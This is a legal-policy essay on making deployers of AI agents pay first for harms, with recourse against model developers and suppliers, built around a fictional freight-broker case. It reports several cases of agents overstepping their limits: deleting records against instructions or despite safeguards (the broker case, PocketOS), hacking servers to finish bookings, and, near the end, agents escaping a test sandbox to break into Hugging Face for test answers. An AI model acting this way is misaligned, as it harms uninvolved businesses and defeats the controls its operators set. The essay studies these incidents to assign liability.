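# Channeling liability for AI agent harms to deployers, with recourse against developers and suppliers

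## The parties behind an AI agent and the ways the law makes them pay

Channeling is a rule of liability law that requires the victims of an activity to seek payment from one designated party. For AI agents, that party could be the deployer, meaning the business that uses an agent under its own authority and in its own dealings. The deployer would pay first and could then try to recover the money from the firms that supplied the model, the adaptations and the tools. Whether this would be an improvement depends on current law, under which the victim faces several firms and has to find a legal ground for claiming against at least one of them.

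### What an agent is and who supplies it

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into steps, and carries them out in other computer systems. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agent uses tools, mostly ordinary software, to do things like search the web, change a database or make a payment.

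*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains why this matters to lawyers by comparing two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may have no further say before the agent enters the card details and buys the ticket. Yao also recounts a March 2026 *New York Times* story about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By morning the agent had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In the terms of *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the man kept "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, and handed over "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it.

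Several parties shape how an agent does its task. The developer trains the foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products can share. A fine-tuner trains that model further for a particular use. A tool provider supplies the software or service that the agent calls to act. The other parties are the deployer and the user, who types the instruction and is often the deployer's employee. One firm can hold more than one of these roles, and other parties are often involved too. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of more than twenty lawyers, academics and company representatives also lists firms that run platforms for building agents and firms that sell finished ones.

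Sources define "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues use it only for a firm that adapts the model, and call the business at the end of the chain the "user". The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the business that uses the system, which is the more useful definition for deciding who pays.

The chain is awkward for the law because knowledge and control are divided among the parties. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limitations of their models and some of the ways they fail, but not how customers will use them. The business deploying the agent knows its own use in detail but may not know about failures the developer has already seen. IMDA's group came to a similar view, that the developer has the most influence over an agent's basic behavior and the deployer can better see where that behavior could do damage.

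### A freight broker and a shop

A freight broker, a business that finds trucks for other companies' goods, might use an AI agent to organize its bookings. The agent runs on a developer's model, which a fine-tuner has adapted to freight paperwork. A tool provider supplies the connection that lets the agent read and edit a delivery database, where wholesalers and shops also keep records.

One night the agent is instructed to clear the broker's expired bookings and to ask before deleting anything else. It hits an access error and gets around it by deleting a whole block of storage, including a shop's order and stock records. The broker works for the shop's wholesaler, and the shop has no contract with the broker or any of the suppliers. The shop loses $1 million from rebuilding the records and missing sales in the meantime.

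If one thousand businesses run agents on the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss like this, they will cause ten losses totaling $10 million in an average year. The risk looks small to any single business, because its expected cost is $10,000 a year and it has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without an incident. A change to the model that halved the risk would save the businesses $5 million a year in total, of which the broker's share would be only $5,000.

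The numbers are fictional, but a similar accident happened in April 2026, when a coding agent wiped the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Rental businesses that used PocketOS temporarily lost access to their customer records and bookings, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Like the shop, they were harmed by an agent they had not put to work.

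In eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blames Cursor's controls on the agent, the broad permissions on cloud host Railway's access tokens, and the backup setup. Crane had an interest in spreading the blame because his own company had deployed the agent. Still, a different firm could have done better on each item, and a court would have to consider all of them.

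### Alignment failure and its neighbors

The broker's accident is an alignment failure, meaning harm caused by an agent pursuing something its developer and deployer did not want. Nobody asked for the deletion, and the broker's instruction ruled it out. The database tool properly executed the command it received.

The same $1 million loss could have had other causes. The broker could have told the agent to delete every entry more than ninety days old, forgetting that these included the shop's records. The agent would have followed the instruction correctly, and the mistake would have been the broker's. Or the agent could have issued a command to delete one expired booking, and a faulty database tool could have erased the whole block. More training for the model would not have prevented that. Or a dishonest employee could have ordered the agent to destroy the shop's records. The developer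 could help prevent this by training the model to refuse, but the harm would still originate with an employee who intended it.

IMDA's group built its own test case around an alignment failure. Alice has told her personal assistant agent to check with her before any high-impact step. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The file with her details is offline for maintenance and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the cloud company's servers to fetch it and makes other customers' documents public. The group did not think the browser tool had malfunctioned, because it had correctly executed the actions the agent selected. The group left open whether the tool's provider should have added safeguards.

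Real incidents are harder to classify. Euronews describes the PocketOS agent as having disregarded a safeguard against destructive commands, which would make the episode an alignment failure. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of a routine task, which sounds more like incompetence. The agent later admitted in a message that nobody had asked it to delete anything, but this is weak evidence of what went on inside it because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model's explanation of its own reasoning need not be true.

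The agent's logs are a better guide, and Yao proposes that courts check them for four things: a goal that a human set, a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harmful act, permission for the act, and the user's confirmation if the act was high-risk. In the broker's case, the logs would show a human goal and a connected step, but no confirmation. They might well show that somebody had given the agent technical permission to delete the storage. So an alignment failure can have causes outside the model, and the broker or the tool provider may have had an easy way to stop it.

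### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A good rule for the shop's $1 million gets the money to the victim, gives firms that could have prevented the loss a reason to take care, and keeps lawyers' and experts' fees from consuming too much of it. IMDA's group listed the first two aims, as compensation and deterrence, alongside accountability and innovation, and repeatedly returned to the cost of litigation. The aims conflict. Dividing blame precisely may sharpen each firm's incentives, but somebody has to pay for the inquiry this requires.

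Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. The shop would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable firm, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. This seems feasible against the broker, which may have given the agent power over records it didn't need or failed to require a person to approve deletions.

A claim is harder to make against parties further up the supply chain. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a non-binding statement on how English law treats harm from AI. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so are developers of narrowly targeted applications. A foundation model developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a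 general-purpose model. On that view, the fine-tuner, whose product is made for freight work, is more likely to be liable than the foundation model developer.

The shop's claim might fail before a court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care. IMDA's group doubted that the company behind Alice's assistant was close enough to the cloud provider to owe it a duty, because the same reasoning could create a duty to the whole world. English courts also normally refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant. This rule could defeat the shop's claim if the court did not treat deleted records as damaged property. For comparison, we will assume that the shop overcomes both obstacles.

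An agent's strange behavior need not defeat a claim, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have foreseen how it would happen. In IMDA's example, the deployer of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts may not have foreseen theft, but could have foreseen that the agent might lose people money. Lost records are likewise a foreseeable risk of an agent that can delete things. Yao notes that California's AB 316 also prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering its autonomy as a standalone defense.

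Opinions differ on how hard proof would be. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UK Taskforce considered the difficulties no worse than those in other fields and pointed to the doctrine of material contribution. Where several careless parties have contributed to one harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, a claimant may succeed by showing that a party's carelessness materially contributed. The two bodies were partly addressing different questions. The Taskforce described what a court could do with the evidence, while the Singapore members were also worried about what it would cost a claimant like the shop to obtain it.

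A negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care, however good the evidence is. IMDA's group accepted that each firm in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care and the break-in might still have happened. The shop would then bear its own $1 million loss. It would have had an easier claim if a human clerk at the broker had carelessly wiped the records, because an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs at work even when it is blameless itself. The Taskforce refuses to extend that rule to software. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot incur liability, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its actions, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

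Under strict liability, the shop can recover its losses without proving that anyone was careless. It has to prove that the agent deleted its records and that this cost $1 million, and whichever party is liable under the rule has to pay. An old common-law example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where water from a reservoir flooded a neighboring mine. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about whether an AI agent is a "dangerous" thing under that case. Some also objected that strict liability treats firms that invest in testing and guardrails the same as firms that do not.

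That objection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a strictly liable broker has an expected bill of $10,000 a year. If an approval step for deletions costs $3,000 a year and halves the risk, it cuts that bill by $5,000, so the broker has reason to install it even though no court will give it credit. Under negligence, the broker's reason depends on whether it expects a court to find it careless without the step. The group also worried that open-ended liability might keep firms out of a market altogether. This worry is harder to answer, and it led the group to consider capping liability and restricting it to high-risk uses.

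Liability for a defective product is strict only in that the shop need not prove carelessness. It must still show that the product was defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. The claim is against whoever made the product, so the defendants would be the developer and perhaps the fine-tuner, but not the broker. Yao would hold developers strictly liable on this basis when an agent drifts to a goal that no human gave it. When an agent pursues an authorized goal by unauthorized means, as the broker's agent did, Yao would look instead at who failed to constrain it, which could be the developer or the deployer.

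The shop would struggle to use product liability today. Whittaker reports that England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI only inside tangible products such as robots, though the Law Commission plans to review it. The European Union's revised directive covers defective AI systems that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. But such statutes mainly protect people and their private property, while the shop has lost business records.

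### Dividing the million

More than one firm may be liable. For example, a court might find the broker, the developer and the fine-tuner all responsible, and set their shares at 50%, 40% and 10%.

Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole $1 million from any one of the firms, and will presumably choose the one with the most money. If the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt, the shop still gets the full amount, and the broker and the developer absorb the missing $100,000. Under proportional liability, each firm owes only its own share: $500,000, $400,000 and $100,000. The shop has to collect from all three, and if the fine-tuner is bankrupt, the shop bears the $100,000 loss rather than the other two firms.

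Under either rule, the shop's own carelessness can reduce the total damages. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Taskforce expects this defense, contributory negligence, to work for AI harms as it does elsewhere. If the shop had ignored warnings to keep a backup and the court assigned it 20% of the blame, the damages would fall to $800,000.

A firm that has paid the victim may have recourse, the right to recover some or all of the money from others who are responsible. Contribution is the form of recourse based on each party's share of responsibility. If the broker has paid the full $1 million, it can claim $400,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the fine-tuner.

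Indemnity is a duty to cover another party's loss, in whole or up to some limit, and it usually comes from a contract. If the developer has promised to indemnify the broker for harm that the model causes, the broker may recover the entire $1 million. If the broker has instead agreed to indemnify the developer, the broker ends up paying the developer's $400,000 as well as its own share. SCL reports that the UK Taskforce expects terms like these to govern most relationships between AI suppliers and their business customers. IMDA's group added that the stronger party to such contracts can push the risk down the chain. The shop, which signed none of these contracts, keeps its claim in negligence, although a court may narrow the duty that one firm owed to outsiders because of a disclaimer between that firm and another.

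Subrogation lets an insurer that has paid a claim take over its customer's right to sue those responsible. If the broker's insurer pays the shop, it can bring the broker's $500,000 contribution claim. The insurer gets no better claim than the broker had, so if the broker gave up its rights against the developer when it signed the developer's terms, the insurer cannot recover the developer's $400,000 either.

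All these recoveries cost money, and experts would argue at length over the shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. IMDA's group foresaw this when it discussed making several firms in the chain strictly liable together and leaving them to sort out their shares through contribution. To keep the victim from waiting, it considered naming one firm, chosen for its financial strength or proximity, to pay first and then seek contributions from the others. The group did not say which firm that should be and thought identifying it would be complex.

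## What channeling means and the proposal for a single liable operator

Drafters of a channeling rule, such as the pay-first rule that IMDA's group considered, must decide whether the victim may sue anyone besides the named firm and whether that firm may recover its payment from others. The two choices are independent, so four arrangements are possible.

### Four ways to channel a claim

Channeling is exclusive if the victim may sue only the named party. The shop could then sue only the broker, even if it could prove that the developer had been careless. Under non-exclusive channeling, the shop gets a straightforward claim against the broker and keeps any other claims it has under the general law. The table shows who ultimately pays the $1 million if a court would again set the shares at 50%, 40% and 10%, and if all three firms can pay.

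| Arrangement | Whom the shop may sue | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, with recourse | The broker | Broker $500,000, developer $400,000, fine-tuner $100,000 |
| Exclusive, without recourse | The broker | Broker $1 million |
| Non-exclusive, with recourse | The broker, or any supplier it has a case against | Broker $500,000, developer $400,000, fine-tuner $100,000 |
| Non-exclusive, without recourse | The broker, or any supplier it has a case against | Whichever firm the shop collects from |

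If recourse works perfectly, exclusivity doesn't affect who bears the loss. But if the broker goes bankrupt, an exclusive rule leaves the shop with no one else to sue, while a non-exclusive rule still lets it try to prove a case against the developer.

Removing recourse has a bigger effect on the suppliers. If the rule is also exclusive, a developer whose model deletes other people's records pays no damages. The international conventions on nuclear power come close to this arrangement. A non-exclusive rule without recourse is harder to defend, because the loss stays with whichever firm the shop can most easily sue.

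A right of recourse also needs a legal ground. A statute could let the broker recover a fixed share from its suppliers, or recover only from a supplier that was careless or sold a defective product. In the second case, the broker has to prove much of what the shop would otherwise have had to prove. The broker and its suppliers still argue about what went wrong inside the agent, but the shop has already been paid.

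### How other liability rules differ

Joint and several liability also lets the shop collect everything from one firm, but the shop must first establish that the firm is liable. A channeling statute designates the broker as the liable party before any accident happens, so the shop doesn't have to argue that the developer is liable. Proportional liability differs more from channeling, because the shop has to pursue each firm for that firm's share. A legislature could combine these rules by making the broker pay the shop in full and then letting the broker collect proportional shares from the suppliers.

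Channeling also does not determine what the shop must prove against the broker. A legislature could channel claims and still require proof of negligence. Most proposals pair channeling with strict liability, because having a single defendant is of limited help to a victim who cannot prove that the defendant was negligent.

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, and the UK Taskforce refused to extend it to software. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had taken the opposite view in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission. The group thought a business that uses a machine in place of a human assistant should be liable for the machine on the same terms, because otherwise it could escape liability by handing the job to a machine.

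This still requires someone to judge the machine's performance. The experts would first apply the standard for human assistants, then switch to the standard of comparable technology once machines do the job better than people. The broker's agent would fail the human standard, because a clerk who was told to ask before deleting and then wiped a whole block of storage would plainly be at fault. Under the later standard, the broker could argue that any comparable agent would have done the same, a defense that a strict channeling rule does not allow.

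### From the expert report to the withdrawn directive

The 2019 report also proposed strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its operation. Two parties could fit this description. A frontend operator decides to use the technology, and a backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. An owner who sends a driverless car on a shopping trip is a frontend operator, and the company that keeps updating the car's software and maps is a backend operator. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever of the two has more control over the risk.

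The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies expected this to be the frontend operator very often, but its reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. It observed that as a system becomes more autonomous, starting it gives less control, and shaping its algorithms through updates gives more influence. The broker starts the agent, but if the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps revising it, the developer might well have more control. The shop's claim would then begin with a dispute over which firm to sue. The group recognized this uncertainty and recommended that legislators specify the liable operator for each kind of technology.

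Their scheme is non-exclusive channeling with recourse. The operator could seek recourse against others who contributed to the risk, such as the producer, and the victim could still bring a separate claim based on fault. The scheme would not have helped the shop, however, because the experts had in mind machines that move through public spaces, such as drones and delivery robots.

The European Parliament went further in October 2020. It cannot introduce legislation itself, so it attached a draft regulation to a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), and asked the Commission to propose the regulation. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

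The draft required operators of "high-risk" AI systems to carry insurance and made them strictly liable for harm the systems caused, unless force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, was to blame. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The shop's loss is about the size of the lower cap. But the caps applied to each operation of a system, however many victims it had, so if the agent had wiped the records of ten such shops in one operation, they would have shared €1 million.

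Parliament made frontend and backend operators jointly and severally liable, with recourse against each other in proportion to their control over the risk. If one operator could not pay its share, the others had to cover it. An operator that had paid could also claim against the producer of a defective system under product liability law. No operator could seek recourse until the victim had received full compensation. This protects the victim but could leave an operator that can pay only part of the compensation unable to pursue anyone.

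A milder rule would apply to systems not on the high-risk list. The law would presume the operator to be at fault, but the operator could avoid liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Parliament left the high-risk list blank. Christiane Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that an earlier version had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies.

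Wendehorst, who devised the frontend and backend distinction, also criticized the draft because strict liability depends only on causation. An employer whose AI system recommended against a job applicant for perfectly good reasons could therefore owe the applicant compensation for not getting the job. Gerhard Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a separate paper with the same title, objected that the concept of a backend operator created needless friction with product liability law. A developer could be both a backend operator and a producer, and the draft referred some of these cases back to the product liability directive. Parliament had narrowed the list of defendants, but a victim could still face more than one defendant and more than one body of law.

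In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting Parliament's draft. The directive would have helped claimants get evidence and allowed courts to presume fault and causation in some circumstances. Claims would still have been brought under national law, mostly based on fault, and the directive named no party to pay first. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) found the design highly complex and its benefits for victims very limited. The directive would have required the Commission to consider strict operator liability again after five years, but the Commission later withdrew the proposal, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

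### Bertolini's single operator

The clearest case for a single payer comes from Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law who has written two studies for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, proposed strict liability for whichever party can best control and manage a risk, as a "single entry point for litigation". At the time, he wanted separate rules for each class of technology and thought sorting systems by risk was no substitute. Bertolini (2025), in a second study with the same title published that July, was willing to use the AI Act's high-risk category, mainly to keep European law consistent.

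He defines the operator as the person or company that controls the AI system and benefits from it by offering products or services. He describes this as the last party in contact with the victim among those that used the system to provide something. In the freight case, that is the broker. The wholesaler was closer to the shop but had no control over the agent. However, freight booking is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop would benefit only if a legislature extended the scheme to agents like the broker's.

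The operator would owe compensation without any finding of fault or defect. Force majeure would be almost the only defense, though Bertolini would consider allowing another when the victim was totally reckless. He rejects Parliament's caps because a single figure cannot suit every application. Two million euros may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car that hits several people. He would also let victims recover every kind of loss that national law recognizes, and damage to the AI system itself if they had bought it from the operator.

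The justification is an old legal maxim that whoever enjoys the benefits of a thing should also bear its burdens. Bertolini does not imply that the operator is at fault. An operator that knows it will have to pay can estimate the cost, insure against it and include the premium in its prices. The share of the premium that customers pay depends on how easily they can go elsewhere.

The statute would also give the operator an express right to sue others along the supply chain. The operator could sue under product liability law or its contracts, or negotiate with a supplier it expects to keep doing business with. Bertolini particularly emphasizes that an operator that has paid many people for the same malfunction can combine those losses into one claim, whereas an individual with a small loss has little reason to fund a case against a manufacturer.

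### Why not make everyone liable?

Parliament's answer to the difficulty of identifying the responsible party was to make all the operators jointly and severally liable. Bertolini thinks this misunderstands the problem, and uses the example of a car accident to explain why.

A man who has lost both arms uses a bionic prosthesis with an AI system that interprets signals from his nerves. He drives off the road in an adapted car and dies. He may have steered badly. The prosthesis may have misread a signal, or failed in a way his training should have taught him to correct. The maintenance firm may have serviced it badly, or he may have missed an appointment. Some of these explanations can be true together, and others exclude each other.

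Lawyers often illustrate uncertain causation with two hunters who fire at the same moment. One bullet hits a third person, and nobody can tell who fired it. Both hunters did the same dangerous thing, so making both liable seems reasonable. Bertolini thinks the car accident is more like not knowing whether the victim was shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. Joint and several liability does not settle who is liable, and if the driver simply made a mistake, neither the manufacturer nor the maintenance firm is liable.

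A legislature could avoid this by making every operator liable just for being an operator. Bertolini accepts that this would work, but objects that each firm would insure against accidents outside its control. The duplicated premiums would raise costs and deter useful activity. He prefers one payer, who can sort out the causes afterward if it is worth the expense.

Alternatively, Bertolini says the legislature could channel claims to both the "provider" and the "deployer" as the AI Act defines them, which would avoid adding another definition to European law. He would rather name both than only one. The provider is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. He thinks the two would rarely overlap. Someone using a branded product would claim against its provider, and someone harmed while another business was using a system would claim against that business. The shop is in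 the second position, so it would still claim from the broker.

Parliament commissioned the study, but that does not mean it adopted the conclusions, and according to Inside Privacy, it was too early in 2025 to predict whether other European institutions would support them. The discussion paper from IMDA's group shows that the idea of a single first payer was still being discussed in 2026, but the paper is not draft legislation.

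### Testing the argument on the broker

The car accident is a strange example for Bertolini, because his own rule would not settle it. Having a single operator saves the family from deciding which supplier to sue, but they would still need evidence that the AI system caused the crash. If the man steered badly while the prosthesis worked properly, there is no AI accident to compensate. The example also shows that "operator" is hard to define, since Bertolini notes that the driver himself might qualify.

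The freight case suits his argument much better. The database's records would probably show that the deletion came from the broker's agent, but it would still be uncertain whether the model, the fine-tuning, the tool's design or the broker's permissions were mostly to blame. The shop doesn't need to know this if the broker must pay in any event. So channeling is most useful when it is clear that the agent was involved but unclear how much each firm behind it contributed. Many accidents with software agents are like this, provided that someone keeps good logs.

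His claim that joint and several liability cannot deal with uncertain causes is too strong. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had already suggested a way. When several firms cooperate to supply parts of what it called a "commercial and technological unit", the victim would only have to show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability. All the firms would then be jointly liable, even if nobody could say which part had failed. The experts worried that firms might otherwise split their products into separate components to hide who was responsible.

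Bertolini's point about cost still holds, but it is hard to say how large that cost would be. If the broker and three suppliers each insured against the same $1 million loss, the shop would still collect only $1 million. If the four insurers could predict who would end up paying, together they should not need to charge much more for claims than one insurer would. But each would have its own administrative costs, and an insurer that could not predict whom the shop would sue might charge as if its own customer were the target. Insuring a single payer is probably cheaper, but by less than the number of policies suggests.

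Naming both provider and deployer weakens this advantage unless the two cover separate situations, as Bertolini intends. But he would also consider making them jointly and severally liable for extra protection, and then both would again have to insure against the same accidents. Inside Privacy interprets the proposal as dividing liability according to each firm's degree of involvement. If courts interpreted a statute that way, the shop would again have to argue about who did what.

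Bertolini also says the operator should be the party best placed to reduce risks and to manage the costs of those that remain. The broker can restrict the agent's permissions, require approval for deletions and buy insurance, but it cannot retrain the model. That limit is a minor difficulty for Bertolini, who doubts that liability does much to prevent accidents, but a serious one for anyone who hopes liability will push developers to spend more on alignment.

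### What happens to the maker's incentives

Bertolini cites Wagner as disagreeing with him about the merits of a strict operator rule. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner warmly welcomed the Commission's plan to extend product liability, which targets makers, and thought it left hardly any room for a second directive on AI. He feared a "resurrection" of strict operator liability. He also thought AI unlikely to cause more harm than systems under human control and described mass harm from AI as a distant prospect, but he was writing in 2022, before businesses were giving language-model agents the power to delete their databases.

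The economic case for letting victims sue makers does not depend on that forecast. If victims can claim only against the deployer, the maker has less reason to build a safe product. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had debated a version of this point. Some argued that as technical failures replace human error, the producer becomes the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Others replied that the user still decides when and where to run the technology, and that producers would pass the cost of insurance on to users. The reply about prices is incomplete, because a developer that pays for accidents can lower its costs by making a safer model, even if its customers cover the rest of the bill.

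Recourse is the natural answer because it makes the developer pay part of the losses. If the developer's share of the thousand businesses' $10 million in yearly losses is 40%, and the businesses always collect it, the developer pays $4 million a year. A change to the model that halves the risk would save the developer $2 million a year, so the developer has reason to make the change if it costs $1.5 million a year. Without recourse, the same change would save the developer nothing in damages.

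Actual recovery is likely to be somewhere in between. If the businesses collect the developer's $400,000 in only three cases out of ten, they recover an average of $120,000 per loss from the developer. The effective recourse share is the fraction of a loss that a deployer can expect to recover from suppliers in practice. Here it is 12% if the businesses get nothing from anyone else. The developer pays $1.2 million a year, and halving the risk saves it only $600,000. It would therefore no longer spend $1.5 million on the change, even though doing so would prevent $5 million in losses.

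Direct claims have to pass the same test before this result can count in favor of Wagner's side. The shop has no access to the agent's logs and perhaps no money for experts. If victims like the shop could make the developer pay its $400,000 in only one case out of ten, direct claims would cost the developer $400,000 a year, a third of what it pays through recourse. Channeling weakens the developer's incentives only if deployers are worse than victims at making it pay. Deployers may be worse if they have signed away their rights. They may also lack a legal ground, since European product liability law excludes business property, which would block the broker's claim as well as the shop's.

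Pooling would raise the recourse share, but the broker is unlikely to have enough losses to pool. With a 1% chance of an accident each year, it can expect to pay for one loss in a century. Bertolini's argument works for a large operator that repeatedly faces the same malfunction. For small deployers, an insurer is more likely to have enough cases to pool, since it would see about ten of these losses a year if it covered all one thousand businesses.

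## Who the deployer is and why the victim's claim should start there

A rule that makes the deployer pay first needs a definition of "deployer" that a court can apply without a long argument. The freight broker is an easy case because it chose the agent, connected it to the database and gave it the night's instructions, but other cases are harder. The European Union's AI Act already contains definitions, but lawmakers wrote them to allocate regulatory duties such as testing and documentation, so they may not suit a rule about damages.

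### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The broker is therefore a deployer. If the fine-tuner sells the finished freight agent under its own brand, it is the provider of that system, and the developer is the provider of the underlying model. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so it doesn't identify a single payer.

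According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or changes its intended purpose.

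Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Its human resources department later uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. The retailer has probably become a provider. Its status would be less clear if it had only retrained the system on newer applications or lowered the cut-off for the shortlist. The broker can't become a provider by modifying its agent in this way, because freight booking isn't high-risk.

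Once a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as one. The original provider must still supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a liability statute borrowed these definitions and channeled claims to the provider, a rejected applicant would have to find out how much the retailer had changed the software before knowing whom to sue. Channeling claims to the deployer would avoid this problem, because the applicant would sue the retailer regardless of any changes it had made. The original provider loses its status only for the purposes of the Act, so the loss shouldn't protect it from the retailer's recourse claim, but a legislature would be wise to say so.

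### Fine-tuners, hobbyists and chains of agents

Even if the fine-tuner's training made the broker's agent so willing to work around access errors, the fine-tuner may not count as the provider of the modified model. The law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines treat only some modifications as creating a new model, and that neither the guidelines nor the Act makes anyone responsible for the compliance of the rest. Because of this gap, the developer and the fine-tuner can each blame the other's training when the broker asks them for money. The shop is unaffected, since it claims from the broker whoever trained the model.

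Consumers are a harder case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The man was acting for himself, so he was not a deployer under the AI Act. A rule that applied only to deployers would leave the gym and the bumped customer to rely on ordinary negligence law. If a company runs the agent for its customers, a legislature could make that company pay first, much as Bertolini suggests for branded products.

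That solution fails if the consumer runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. Nobody else operates the agent, and the developer cannot monitor or switch off a copy on someone's home computer. A legislature could make the consumer strictly liable, but most consumers couldn't pay a large claim and have no customers to share the cost with. By contrast, a freelance accountant who runs the same model for clients is a deployer, and so is a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud. Axios asks who should pay when such an agent harms another company. Under a deployer rule, the business that built the agent pays, though it may struggle to recover anything from whoever published the model.

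The definition becomes harder to apply when agents delegate work to other agents. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits up a task and assigns the parts to specialist agents, often from different companies. The broker's agent might pass its cleanup job to a second company's database agent, which might then call a third company's storage agent. No human chose this combination, and the broker may not know that the other agents exist.

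Srinivasan argues that existing doctrines don't fit. The rules on defective components depend on a manufacturer having selected the parts, and an employer's liability depends on somebody having authorized the worker. Courts could hold the companies jointly liable, but only with a record of what each agent sent to the next. She wants regulators to require logs of every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent, and legislators to specify how to divide liability. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

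Channeling liability to the deployer is simpler. The broker set the task, so it would pay for harm caused anywhere in the chain, and the law would treat the other companies' agents as tools the broker's agent had called. The broker also could not escape liability by delegating the risky steps. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether the party responsible for the coordinating agent should be strictly liable for a whole swarm.

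There is more than one deployer if the agents belong to businesses with separate aims. For example, the broker's agent and the wholesaler's agent might exchange messages about a late delivery and wipe the shop's records between them, each acting properly on the other's messages. The best rule is probably to make both businesses jointly and severally liable. The shop still wouldn't have to investigate the suppliers behind either one.

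If strict liability applied only to high-risk systems, chains of agents would cause another problem. Schnurr points out that an agent with access to a whole organization's systems may start doing high-risk work, such as sorting job applicants, that nobody deployed it to do. He considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That may work for regulators, but whether a deployer was strictly liable would then depend on which tasks its agent took on. Defining the deployer's liability by the kind of harm would be easier.

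### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

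OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents, so it was both developer and deployer. Hugging Face's claim would be against OpenAI whether the law made the deployer or the developer liable, and OpenAI would have no separate developer to seek recourse from. It would bear the whole loss under either rule and have the same reason to prevent another incident. Strict liability would help Hugging Face by removing the need to prove carelessness, but that benefit does not depend on channeling liability to the deployer.

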